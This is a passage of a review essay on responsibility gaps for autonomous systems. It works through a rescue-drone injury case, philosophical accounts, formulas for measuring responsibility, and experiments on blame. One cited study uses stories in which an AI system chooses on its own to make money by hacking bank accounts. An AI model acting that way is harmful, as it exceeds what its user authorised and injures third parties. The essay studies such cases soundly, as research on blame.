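The line between the second case and the third depends on how precisely a person has to foresee a harm. Danaher (2017) discusses this in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, citing the legal scholar Neha Jain. Lawyers disagree about whether a reckless person must have recognised the specific type of harm or only a general category of harm. If the category could be as broad as "something may go wrong", every leader would count as having foreseen any harm, and Danaher warns that a standard so easy to meet could put people off useful machines. If the description had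 to be as narrow as "this man beside this rock", everyone would be excused. "A drone may land on someone it has not detected" lies between the two, and anyone who lets aircraft land among hikers ought to foresee that.

Opacity kept the coordinator from predicting the spot, but she knew beforehand that she could not predict it. Similarly, people expect a driver who cannot see the road ahead in fog to slow down. Himmelreich suggests that the more is at stake, the more a person has to find out, especially if her role involves decisions that affect others. A leader who cannot understand a machine therefore has more reason to look at how it was tested, and to restrict what it may do if the testing was limited. Wood's stricter view, that handlers are responsible for what their systems do, is easier to accept for people trained as handlers.

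Still, she did not accept whatever the drone might do simply by using a machine she knew to be opaque. If she had, foresight would again make no difference to her responsibility. In the case of the battery, it is useful to ask why anyone had left the drone able to drop things in flight. The maker is at fault if it knew about that ability and kept quiet, but nobody is at fault if nobody could reasonably have discovered it.

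### Two careful leaders, one injury

Imagine 900 rescue services with the same drones, the same limits and equally careful coordinators. Each drone team makes one landing, with a 1 in 900 chance of injuring a bystander. On average, one coordinator's team will injure someone. Philosophers who believe in resultant moral luck think that a person's responsibility can depend on outcomes beyond her control, so they can say that only the unlucky coordinator is responsible for an injury. Himmelreich does not rely on this kind of luck. On his account, all 900 coordinators took the same risk and can be asked to justify it.

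Nyholm describes a proposal by Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin for the same problem with self-driving cars. They think it unfair to single out the users whose cars happen to hit someone, because every user imposes the same risk. They would hold all users collectively responsible, through a tax or compulsory insurance. The 900 rescue services could likewise pay into a fund for anyone their drones injure.

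A fund can pay the bystander's bills, but a person has to explain to him why a drone landed where he was standing. Only one of the 900 coordinators owes anyone that explanation, and she can owe it without deserving more blame than the others.

### Taking responsibility without being to blame

Trystan Goetze's account of responsibility in *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the American Philosophical Association's blog, includes that duty. Parents may not be able to foresee or prevent a child's misbehaviour, and other people don't blame them as if they had done it themselves, but do expect them to apologise, explain, discipline the child and clear up the mess. Goetze attributes this to "moral entanglement", in which part of one person's identity is so bound up with someone else that nobody can say where her own agency ends. Developers and the people who deploy their systems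 are entangled with those systems through their professional roles. They should explain what the system did, apologise for its mistakes and try to correct them.

The coordinator could do most of this. She could visit the bystander, tell him why she had let the drones land unsupervised, and press the rescue service for a narrower rule. Goetze also wants people to replace systems whose decisions nobody can explain. That is too strict for a rescue service if its opaque drones find more walkers alive than any alternative. The bystander also gets nothing if nobody steps forward, and a company can apologise without giving up much. Goetze presents the idea as a complement to legal and professional rules.

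Taking responsibility in this way does not provide a culprit, but the lack of a culprit is only one of four responsibility gaps that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguished in 2021. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) summarises them. A culpability gap arises when nobody is fit to blame. A moral accountability gap arises when the people involved cannot make sense of what they did and explain it to one another, and a public accountability gap arises when citizens cannot get an explanation from those who act on their behalf. The fourth gap, in active responsibility, is forward-looking and arises when people do not see preventing harm as their job.

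The mountain search could have any of these gaps without the others. If everyone was careful, nobody is to blame, but the rescue service may still be able to tell an inquiry exactly what it permitted and why. Or an inquiry may find someone to blame at once, because the maker, the installer and the service each left bystanders' safety to somebody else. Better logs help with both kinds of accountability, and giving a named person the job of protecting bystanders helps with active responsibility. No design can close a culpability gap when nobody did anything wrong, and it is not obvious that anyone should want to.

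### Why a missing culprit might matter

One of the two reasons for concern that Königs examines is that people who cannot be blamed will stop taking care. He replies that careless people can still be blamed, so they still have an incentive to be careful. This is right in principle, but it depends on someone being able to tell afterwards who was careful. If the drone keeps no record of the limits its coordinator set, a coordinator who never thought about bystanders can give the same account as one who did.

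Sparrow raises the other concern, that killing people when no one is responsible treats them like vermin. Königs answers that there are other ways to show respect, such as monuments or a minute's silence, and that the best way is to avoid killing civilians, which may sometimes favour autonomous weapons. A minute's silence seems a poor substitute for someone explaining why a person died. A careful leader can give that explanation even when she is not to blame, so the duty to answer meets much of Sparrow's concern.

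People may also want somebody to punish. In 2016, Danaher used the term "retribution gap" for cases where people want to punish someone but nobody is a suitable target, and he worried that such gaps would damage trust in the legal system. Königs thinks society should not cater to this desire to punish. It is at least a reason to be careful about whom an inquiry names, since the coordinator is the easiest person to find.

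In his later paper, Danaher argues that people should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap when they face a tragic choice. In such a choice, two obligations conflict, neither outweighs the other, and any decision leaves a moral stain. A doctor with time to save only one of two patients may face one. People cope with tragic choices by pretending they are not tragic, passing them to someone else, or making them and living with the result. Passing the choice to another person only moves the burden, whereas a machine feels no distress. Danaher thinks this relief is worth having, but people get it only if others do not then hold whoever delegated the choice responsible. He limits the argument to tragic choices and to systems that people have good reason to consider reliable.

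The planning program might have to make a tragic choice if a second walker went missing and the team could reach only one of them in time. The drone's landing was not a tragic choice, since it could have come down somewhere else. Even for the two walkers, the case for a responsibility gap is doubtful. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci argues that hospital managers who let a machine allocate their resources are as responsible for the result as if they had decided themselves. Danaher replies that a decision to delegate can be blameless even when the choice it passes on is not, and compares it to taking a dispute to an arbitrator. But an arbitrator can give reasons and defend them. If one walker dies because of the program's choice, the coordinator may be spared some guilt, but the walker's family will have nobody to ask unless she answers for how the program sets its priorities.

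### The leader who did everything right

Suppose the coordinator had proper training, checked how the drones behaved near people, set sensible limits and kept watch, yet a drone still injured a bystander in a way she knew was possible but very unlikely.

| View | Verdict on her |
|---|---|
| Matthias | Not responsible, because she lacked enough control |
| Sparrow | Responsible if the drone was merely unpredictable; unfair to blame if it really chose for itself |
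| Himmelreich | Answerable for the risk, and may owe an apology, but not to blame |
| Nyholm | One of the responsible people, with a share that depends on her role |
| *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* | A candidate for blame, which need not follow |
| Königs | Not to blame, and no great cause for concern |
| Goetze | Not clearly to blame, but should explain, apologise and help put things right |

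Some of this disagreement is about words. Matthias, for example, treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, while Himmelreich's claim is mainly about who must answer for the choice. Oimann and Tollon argue in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* that the dispute over gaps largely follows older disputes about responsibility itself, especially about how much weight to give reactions such as resentment and gratitude. Whether someone finds a gap here depends on whether they think a leader who does not deserve resentment can still be responsible in the sense of owing an answer.

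Himmelreich's verdict fits the case best because it avoids blaming the coordinator for bad luck while still giving the bystander someone who must explain why he was exposed to the risk. It also implies that a person asked to lead such a team should accept only if she has the information to justify her permissions and the authority to refuse a machine she cannot justify using. Without a real choice about whether to deploy the drones, she would lack even the control that Himmelreich's argument requires.

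### When too many people qualify

In most real accidents, at least one person did something wrong, and often several did. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized outside Zeebrugge in March 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship was unstable to begin with. Several people were responsible, so the chapter does not count this as a responsibility gap. The difficulty was working out who was responsible for what, and how far, which philosophers call the problem of many hands.

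To the bystander, fault shared among several parties can look like a gap in which no one is responsible. Suppose the maker tested its drones only on empty fields, the installer shortened the safe distance, the rescue service gave the coordinator four drones when she could watch two, and she did not ask about any of it. Each can point to the other three, and each lapse on its own may seem too small to explain the injury. An inquiry that calls this a gap excuses four parties who could all have done better, while one that blames a single party, most likely the coordinator, makes her answer for the others' faults too. The inquiry therefore needs a way to compare what each party contributed.

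## Can each party's share of responsibility be measured?

Courts already divide fault by percentage, as a jury did after a fatal Tesla crash, but jurors don't have to show how they reached their figures. Computer scientists and engineers have proposed formulas that measure causal responsibility rather than blame, although a party that made no difference to the outcome has a good argument against being blamed.

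### How close each party came to deciding the outcome

The simplest test of whether someone caused a harm is to ask whether it would have happened without them. This test fails when more people contribute than the outcome required. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, no single voter made a difference. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, therefore ask how many other things would have had to change before one person's act became decisive. If *N* is the smallest such number, that person's share is

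1/(*N* + 1).

In the 11–0 election, five other people would have to switch sides before one voter could decide the result, so each voter's share of responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each winning voter could have changed the result alone and has a share of 1, while the losing voters have 0.

Suppose the rescue service, the installer and the coordinator had decided by majority vote whether drones could land near people. If all three voted yes, one of them would have to switch to no before either remaining yes vote became decisive, so *N* is 1 and each party has a share of 1/2. If the coordinator voted no and the other two voted yes, each yes vote was decisive, so the service and the installer each have a share of 1 and the coordinator has 0.

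The shares add up to 1.5 in the unanimous vote and 2 in the split one, so an inquiry could not use them directly to divide a compensation bill. Halpern later wrote in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) that the degree of responsibility "does not act like probability at all". In one of his examples, two people vote for the winner, one casting eight votes and the other three. The person with eight votes has a share of 1, and the person with three has a share of 1/2, because those three votes would become decisive if the other person split the eight evenly.

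The result also depends on how the parties' failings combine. Suppose the maker, the installer, the rescue service and the coordinator were each careless about bystanders. If the injury required all four lapses, each party has a share of 1. If any one lapse was enough to cause the injury, one party's care would have prevented it only if the other three had also been careful, so each has a share of 1/4. An inquiry has to establish which case applies before it can use the formula.

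Chockler and Halpern have a separate measure, the degree of blame, which is the share of responsibility a person could expect to have, given what the person knew before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one has live bullets and none of them knows which. The marksman with live bullets has a share of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Chockler and Halpern add that what a person should have known may matter more in law than what the person did know, which would count against a coordinator who never asked how her drones choose a landing spot. Both measures leave out a person's intentions and alternatives, so Chockler and Halpern do not offer them as a test of moral responsibility.

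### How much the machine's advice leaves open

Douer and Meyer object that this approach needs a known set of actions and a known outcome. Someone designing a team wants to know how much a person will contribute on average, over many decisions whose results are uncertain. Their Responsibility Quantification model, or ResQu, uses entropy, which measures in bits how uncertain an outcome is. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of zero. If *X* is the person's action and *p*(*x*) is the probability of each possible action,

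H(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*).

Let *Y* be the machine's classification, such as "safe to land" or "unsafe". H(*X*|*Y*) is the uncertainty that remains about the person's action once someone knows what the machine said. The person's share is

Resp = H(*X*|*Y*) / H(*X*).

A coordinator who always follows the drone's recommendations has a share of 0, because anyone who knows the recommendation also knows her decision. If her decisions are unrelated to its recommendations, her share is 1. The top of the fraction also equals H(*X*,*Y*) − H(*Y*), where H(*X*,*Y*) is the entropy of the action and the classification together. Two of the team's 2019 papers misprint the last term as H(*X*).

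Suppose the drone recommends landing at half the spots it examines, and the coordinator follows 90 per cent of its advice, both for and against landing. Her decisions also divide evenly, so H(*X*) is one bit. The remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, so her share is 0.47. If she follows 99 per cent of the advice, her share is only 0.08, though she has a full veto in both cases.

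| Advice she follows | Her share |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.47 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 100% | 0 |

Her share can be much larger than the proportion of decisions she changes. At 90 per cent, she overrules the drone one time in ten, but her share is nearly a half because one cannot tell from the drone's advice when she will overrule it.

### A weapon operator's share

Douer and Meyer applied the model to a weapon that detects objects and classifies them as targets or non-targets, while an operator decides whether to engage. In their main example, one object in five is a target. The operator and the machine observe different features of each object. The operator and the machine each have a sensitivity, which is how well they can tell targets from non-targets. Douer and Meyer assume that the operator is perfectly rational and knows how good the machine is.

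The operator's share falls below 20 per cent if the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, and is close to zero if it is more than three times as sensitive. When the two are equally sensitive, the share is 40 to 60 per cent if both are good and 60 to 80 per cent if both are poor, because poor advice gives the operator little reason to change a judgement. Douer and Meyer conclude that simple demands to keep a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile". As the machine improves, a sensible operator overrules it less often, regardless of the operator's formal authority.

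The operator's share rises when the operator and the designers disagree about which mistakes are worse. If the machine is three times as sensitive as the operator, the share is normally below 10 per cent, but it reaches 40 to 50 per cent when the operator's threshold for engaging is more than ten times higher or lower than the machine's. A coordinator could have a similar reason to overrule an excellent drone if its maker cared more about landing close to the walker than about keeping away from bystanders.

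Douer and Meyer also find that an operator who approves each action can have the same share of responsibility as one who can veto it, because the same information goes into the decision. Their model reaches this result by leaving out time. Timing is decisive for the coordinator, because her veto would come too late to stop most landings.

### Measured and felt responsibility

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) tested whether people behave as the model predicts. Sixty students at Tel Aviv University acted as quality inspectors, judging whether rectangles of varying height were intact or defective items. Defective items were taller on average, but their heights overlapped with those of intact items. For half the students, the overlap was so large that they could not judge well by eye. A red or green square showed an automatic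 classifier's classification of each item. Everyone did 100 trials with a poor classifier and 100 with a good one, and the first 50 of each were mainly for practice.

| Student's own judgement | Classifier | Share predicted | Share measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Poor | 69% | 77% |
| Poor | Good | 12% | 46% |
| Good | Poor | 87% | 85% |
| Good | Good | 47% | 60% |

In a second experiment, 30 students with poor judgement used two good classifiers. One weighted mistakes the same way as the students' scoring, and the students' share of responsibility was 43 per cent, against a predicted 12. The other was set so strongly towards catching defects that it flagged 65 per cent of the intact items. With that classifier, the students' share was 85 per cent, against a predicted 73, which supports the claim that people rely less on a capable machine if it weights mistakes differently from them.

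Across the six averages from both experiments, the correlation between predicted and measured shares was 0.98. That figure makes the model look more accurate than it was, because predicted and measured averages can rise and fall together even when some predictions are far off. The model's large errors were for students with poor judgement who had a good classifier and trusted themselves too much. In the first experiment, these students' decisions were less accurate than the classifier's own, so they would have done better to obey it and have no share of the responsibility. Likewise, a bigger share for the coordinator doesn't help bystanders if her drone is better than she is at spotting them.

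Douer and Meyer also asked the students how much they had relied on each classifier and how much it had contributed. The answers followed the measured shares closely, with a correlation of 0.94 across the six averages. However, the students' sense of their own responsibility depended more on how good they thought the classifier was than on what they had contributed. The students learned after every trial whether they had been right. A coordinator who stops a landing may never find out whether it would have hurt anyone, so she has less evidence for judging her own contribution.

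### Judging a single decision

A measure of responsibility averaged over many decisions is of little use in an inquiry into one injury. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) propose two measures for a single past event. One estimates how much of the information behind a decision came from the person, and the other estimates how reasonable the decision was.

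In Douer and Meyer's example, a warning system reports a problem. The warning alone would put the chance of a real problem at 72 per cent, but the person has seen strong evidence against it, which alone would put the chance at 1 per cent. Combining the two gives 8 per cent. This is much closer to the person's estimate than to the system's, and by a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions, the person supplied 79 per cent of the information. Rejecting the warning had an expected value of 7.6, compared with −8.4 for accepting it. The person rejected it, but the problem was real and the loss was 20. Douer and Meyer still give the decision the top reasonableness score of 1 because it was the best choice on the evidence.

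Such a score could protect a careful leader from unfair blame in hindsight. Douer and Meyer mention the Swiss bank UBS, which lost more than $2 billion through unauthorised trading in 2011. Its chief executive and the co-heads of its equities team resigned after an inquiry found that the bank had not acted on a warning from its own systems. Whether the bank's inaction was unreasonable depends partly on how often those systems gave false warnings, but Douer and Meyer do not work out the figures for the case.

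However, the reasonableness score is flawed because it depends on the units used for payoffs. The score for an action with expected value *U* is e^*U* divided by the same expression for the best action. Accepting the warning would therefore have scored e⁻¹⁶, which is practically zero. If an investigator recorded the same payoffs in tens instead of units, the same decision would score e⁻¹·⁶, or about 0.20. A score of 1 means that the person made the best choice whatever the scale, but lower scores mean little until people agree on one.

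### Dividing a harm among several parties

ResQu compares one person with one automated system. For larger teams, *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result. With two parties, this means calculating how much each one's conduct raised the probability of harm, first assuming the other party did its best to prevent the harm and then using what the other party actually did, and averaging the two results.

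Their example is a crash between two self-driving cars at a snowy junction. Neither car braked, which made the crash certain. If they had braked, car A would have had an 80 per cent chance of stopping and car B a 40 per cent chance. They would then have crashed only if both slid, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12.

- If B had braked, A's failure to brake would have raised the probability of a crash from 0.12 to 0.60. As B did not brake, it raised it from 0.20 to 1. The average increase is 0.64.
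- If A had braked, B's failure would have raised it from 0.12 to 0.20. As A did not, it raised it from 0.60 to 1. The average increase is 0.24.

The shares add up to 0.88, which is all of the risk except the 0.12 that the cars could not have removed. Car A has the larger share because it was better able to stop.

The same method works for comparing the drone's maker with the coordinator. Suppose a better detector would have prevented 80 per cent of landings on people, and a coordinator watching four drones could have stopped one in three such landings, independently of the detector. The maker fitted the poor detector and the coordinator was not watching. The maker's share is then 0.67 and hers is 0.20. If she had only one drone and could have stopped every bad landing, the maker's share would fall to 0.40 and hers would rise to 0.60 for the same inattention. Giving her four drones therefore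 reduces her share, but the rescue service chose that number, so a fair calculation would include the service as a third party.

Mu and Najib say they are not trying to formalise moral responsibility. Their method also requires a probability for every combination of actions the parties might have taken, and after a real accident those probabilities would be the main point of dispute.

*Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (George, Guenov and colleagues, 2026) measures causal responsibility when machines and people get in one another's way. It counts how many possible moves an agent takes away from someone, compared with the agent staying still. In one simulation, a robot crosses the path of seven pedestrians, and the robot and one pedestrian both block the same two moves of another pedestrian. If either had stayed still, the other would still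 have blocked those moves, so each scores zero individually, even though they took away two moves as a group.

When George and colleagues scored groups as well as individuals, they found that the robot restricted all seven pedestrians. Using individual scores alone, they had identified only three. They then ranked the agents by influence, and the rankings mostly agreed with those based on Shapley values. In the mountain search, two drones might cut off a hiker's only way down a ledge. Investigators who examined each drone separately could conclude that neither had made a difference, and might never ask why the planning program sent both. The 2026 simulations use a grid and agents that do not adapt to one another. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group, extends the individual score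 to continuous movement.

### Where the numbers mislead

A coordinator who ignores the drone and tosses a coin has a ResQu share of 1. This is correct in the sense that the drone has no influence on what she does, but she would be a poor choice for the job. A coordinator who always does the opposite of what the drone recommends has a share of 0, because its advice predicts her decisions perfectly.

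The choice of data can also make the result meaningless. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve nearly all of its permission requests. If an analyst uses only a list of requests and answers, the machine's recorded action is always a request, so it can't account for differences in the users' decisions. The formula then gives a share of 1 to anyone who has ever refused a request. To get a meaningful figure for the coordinator, the rescue service would have to ask her about spots the drone had rejected as well as those it recommended.

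Douer and Meyer assume that the person and the machine behave in a stable way and that someone knows the relevant probabilities. But a software update can suddenly change the drone's behaviour, and the coordinator may check less carefully as she tires. They suggest recalculating the share of responsibility at intervals to see whether it settles, though it may never settle in a job where the software changes every month.

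The share also doesn't reflect how much is at stake. If the coordinator overrules the drone in one case out of a hundred, her share is 0.08, even if those are the cases where someone is standing in the way and she prevents a great deal of harm.

Whether the coordinator is to blame depends partly on which of her decisions an inquiry examines. Douer and Meyer put the human contribution at zero when a system both chooses and carries out an action, as in automatic emergency braking. By that standard, she had no share in the landing that injured the bystander. But the injury would not have happened if she had not given the drones permission to land, so Chockler and Halpern's formula gives her a share of 1 for the permission. Whether she deserves blame for giving permission depends on whether the risk was reasonable.

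### Finding an empty veto

The ResQu share is most useful before anyone is hurt, as a test of whether a person's formal authority has any effect. Douer and Meyer describe a weapon operator who sits in an isolated room and presses a button to authorise firing whenever a light comes on. The weapon cannot fire without the operator, but the light determines every press, so the operator's share is zero. They suggest using the share to gauge meaningful human control, which requires a person to have at least some causal responsibility. A high share is not enough to establish such control, as the example of the coin-tossing coordinator shows.

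A low share needs further investigation, because a coordinator who studies every photograph and agrees with a very good drone 99 per cent of the time gets the same 0.08 as one who approves almost everything by reflex. The rescue service could tell them apart by planting bad landings in an exercise. If the coordinator misses them, the service should not count her veto as a safeguard. It could then give her a camera she controls, more time, or fewer drones, and repeat the exercise.

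*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) describes operators at an Israeli dairy who can overrule an alert but have no good reason to. When a sensor reports that a milk tank is empty, the control-room operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About one alert in 4,000 is false. The operators thought they could tell whether a tank was empty about 90 per cent of the time, but even when an operator believes that there is still milk in the tank, the alert is right more than 99 per cent of the time. Flushing a tank that still holds milk costs 5,040 shekels on average, and checking one that turns out to be empty costs 750. Ignoring a suspicion therefore costs about 11 shekels on average, while acting on it costs nearly 750. The operator should always obey the alert, so his share of the responsibility is zero.

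Douer and colleagues then told five people at the dairy a story about an operator who obeyed a false alert and ruined 10,000 shekels' worth of milk. The dairy's control-room operator thought the man in the story bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor held him fully responsible, and the finance chief, the quality manager and a production worker gave similar ratings. Douer and colleagues treat these interviews as anecdotal and consider the high ratings unjustified. But the supervisor in the story had filled that tank only half an hour earlier, and several of the people who blamed the operator complained that he had not consulted the supervisor. The calculation relies on the operator's memory and leaves out what a colleague could have told him. The operator had nothing to add over a year of alerts, but a call to the supervisor that morning would probably have saved the milk.

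## Whom do people blame when a machine teammate errs?

Several people at the dairy blamed an operator for obeying an alert that, according to the calculation, he should always obey. Newspapers, colleagues and the bystander's family may judge the coordinator in the same way, long before an inquiry has worked out anybody's share of the responsibility. Psychologists have studied these reactions mainly by asking people to read invented stories, and readers blame the human in some and the machine in others.

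### The human half of a lending team

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 1,801 participants in total. Each participant read about a two-member team that assessed loan applications at a bank. The team was either a person and an AI system or two people. An audit then found that the team had made a mistake, but nothing in the story showed which member had made it. Participants divided the responsibility between the two members on a slider from 0 to 100.

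| Study | The team's mistake | Person judged | Share with an AI partner | Share with a human partner | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Discriminatory loan limits | Oneself | 47.8 | 40.8 | 7.0 |
| 2 | Falsified client information | An employee | 65.6 | 51.4 | 14.2 |
| 2 | Wrong file numbers | An employee | 65.0 | 53.8 | 11.1 |
| 3 | Loans that clients could not repay | Oneself | 58.9 | 48.5 | 10.4 |
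| 4 | Discriminatory loan limits | "Jo" | 64.1 | 55.1 | 9.0 |
| 4 | Discriminatory loan limits | Oneself | 55.6 | 45.3 | 10.3 |

(For the falsified information, the paper's text gives a mean of 64.6 instead of 65.6, which would make the difference 13.2.) The person always received more of the responsibility when the partner was an AI system, but not always most of it. In the first study, participants with an AI partner assigned slightly more than half to the AI.

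Nyilasy and colleagues think the reason is that an AI system seems less autonomous than a person. It works within instructions and guardrails, so people assume that the human had discretion and could have questioned or overruled it. In the second study, participants rated the human as having much more freedom than the AI, and these ratings accounted statistically for about 44 per cent of the effect. But participants gave the ratings after assigning responsibility, so some may have chosen them to fit the judgement they had already made. The results did not support two other explanations. Participants with an AI partner did not feel a greater threat to their self-worth, and although people thought the AI had less of a mind than a human colleague, this did not explain how they divided the responsibility.

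The effect appeared in all four studies, so it is unlikely to be a fluke, even though Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister the studies (publish their plans in advance). But every story was about bank lending, and nobody in the studies had actually assessed a loan. The slider also left out the bank that set up the team and the company that supplied the AI. In the second study, one of the three questions was about who should take most of the punishment. That question may have pushed answers towards the human, because it is unclear what punishing an AI system would involve. Participants in the first study judged only who was more responsible, and the difference there was the smallest.

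### The nearest person

Accidents had suggested a similar pattern before anyone ran these experiments. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame for a failure she had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

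One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the tubes that measured the plane's airspeed. Without a reliable reading, the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane, and the computer stopped protecting it against a stall, in which the wings lose lift. One of the junior pilots pulled back on the stick and raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The other tried to take over, but neither could feel through his own stick what the other was doing, so one pushed while the other pulled.

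The stall warning then misled them. When the nose was extremely high, the computer rejected the readings as invalid and the warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze.

French investigators listed a combination of causes of the crash, including the cockpit's feedback and the crew's training. American news reports concentrated on the pilots, who had suffered a "total loss of cognitive control". Further down, one report mentioned that Airbus had known about the icing problem and had begun replacing the tubes, but not yet on this plane. Elish attributes part of this imbalance to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working properly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. This one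 had, so the pilots were officially the only part of the system that could have failed.

The pilots made a fatal mistake, and Elish accepts that they had enough information to react. But she argues that years of monitoring an automated plane had left the junior pilots with little practice at flying by hand, and that other people had designed their job that way.

A court has since taken a very different view from those early reports. According to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026), a lower court cleared Airbus and Air France in 2023 because it found some imprudence but no indisputable causal link to the crash. In May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted them of involuntary manslaughter. Airways reports that the court held them "solely and entirely responsible", citing the known icing risk and inadequate pilot training. The verdict is not final.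 Newsday (2026) reports that both companies said they would appeal, and Airbus (2026) objects that the verdict contradicts the public prosecutor's submissions.

The conviction fits Elish's account better than it may seem to, because she expects moral crumple zones to form soon after a well-publicised accident, while the causes are still unclear. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer, but by then nearly two years had passed since the first overdose and investigators had already found the software error. Elish chose her cases to illustrate an idea, so they cannot show how often operators take the blame. They suggest that the coordinator is most at risk of being blamed in the first days, when reporters know who was in charge of the search and nobody has analysed the drone's log.

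### When people blame the machine

People often shift blame to the machine once they know what it did. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) reports five studies about a car with two drivers, one who drives and one who monitors and can intervene. In some stories, the first driver is on a safe course and the second swerves into a pedestrian. Readers mainly blamed the second driver, whether it was a human or a machine. In others, the first driver heads for the pedestrian and the second fails to intervene, so both are at fault, and readers blamed the human more.

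The extra blame placed on the human varied widely between studies. It was about 17 points out of 100 in each of the first two, but less than 3 in the last, which used realistic newspaper articles and a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans. That last difference is real but too small to settle most arguments about fault.

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, varied the machine's autonomy directly, which provides better evidence of its effect than ratings participants give afterwards. In their stories, an AI system makes money for its user by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated the user and the AI on separate scales from 0 to 100, so they could blame one more without blaming the other less.

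| Who decided what | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking banks | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and it chose hacking | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| The AI chose both the aim and the method | 49.4 | 73.2 |

People therefore seem to blame whoever made the harmful choice. The coordinator's position is closest to the second row, since she set the aim and the drone chose the spot. One important difference is that the AI in the experiment chose to commit a crime, while the drone carried out a permitted landing badly.

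In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, 300 participants read about a legal decision in which AI played a small, moderate or large part. As the AI's part grew, ratings of human responsibility fell from 5.6 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale, and ratings of the AI's responsibility rose from 2.0 to 4.8. The stories also described how much authority the human had, so the ratings partly reflect what participants had just been told.

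Some experiments find hardly any difference in how much people blame machines and humans. In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), people assigned similar levels of blame and causal responsibility to AI and human advisers on bail decisions. Carro and Lagnado also cite studies of self-driving vehicles in which people blamed the system more than the human, and an agricultural study in which people blamed a robot less than a person or a company for the same decision.

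### Why the experiments disagree

Whether readers knew who had made the mistake explains much of the conflict. When they knew that only the machine had erred, they mostly blamed the machine. When both had erred, or nobody could tell who had, they put more of the blame on the human. Until someone reads the log, the public knows only that the coordinator's team injured someone, and may blame her. If the log later shows that the drone detected the bystander and landed anyway, people may blame the drone and its maker instead.

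Blame also depends on who else could be at fault. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped security tests, participants judged the user less harshly, even though in the new story the user had also left the AI unsupervised. Their ratings of the AI hardly changed. A two-ended slider like the one in the lending studies cannot measure such a shift, and it may overstate how much responsibility people would assign to an employee if they could also blame her employer.

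Participants in the fourth lending study were also easier on themselves, giving themselves about 8 points less than they gave "Jo" in the same position beside an AI. The effect of having an AI partner was about the same size whether they were judging themselves or Jo. However, all these participants were imagining an equal partner. A team leader has authority over the machine and would probably receive more blame than a colleague would, but the lending studies did not test that.

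The way people describe a machine can also affect who gets blamed. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo (2024) described an AI to some participants as "Tony", who could make intentional decisions and liked to play the guitar. Describing the AI as having a mind increased the blame it received, and Carro and Lagnado note that it also reduced the human's accountability. Wiles and colleagues found an effect in the same direction among managers whose firms already listed AI agents on their charts, though it was statistically weak. The lending studies described the AI only as a teammate, not as a tool, so they did not test whether the word made a difference. Still, a rescue service that gives its drones names and personalities may make it easier for people to forget who set the drones' limits.

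### Whether leaders feel responsible

Participants who imagined themselves in the lending team took more responsibility when working with an AI than with a colleague. It is harder to find out how responsible people feel after actually working with a machine, and Douer and Meyer found that this feeling may not match what a person contributed.

*Rethinking personhood and agency* offers a possible explanation based on the "sense of agency", psychologists' term for the feeling of causing one's own actions and their results. This feeling is not a reliable guide to actual control, and it may weaken when a machine seems to act for itself, even if the person has as much control as before. A coordinator might feel less in charge of a drone that announces its decisions than of one that silently flies to a map reference, even though the coordinator can recall both with the same key.

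Writers on defence worry about commanders in particular. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that decision-makers under stress may leave moral responsibility to a system that seems objective. *Exploring human-autonomous interactions* (2026), an editorial, lists "responsibility shift" among the risks of autonomous systems. Devitt fears that some operators may become detached, while others feel overly responsible for one part of a large system and suffer moral injury, which is lasting distress at having taken part in something they believe was wrong. These concerns are reasonable, but these writers have not measured the effects they describe. Stories about bank loans cannot settle the matter, because someone whose drone has killed a person may react quite differently from someone moving a slider.

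### Blame and desert

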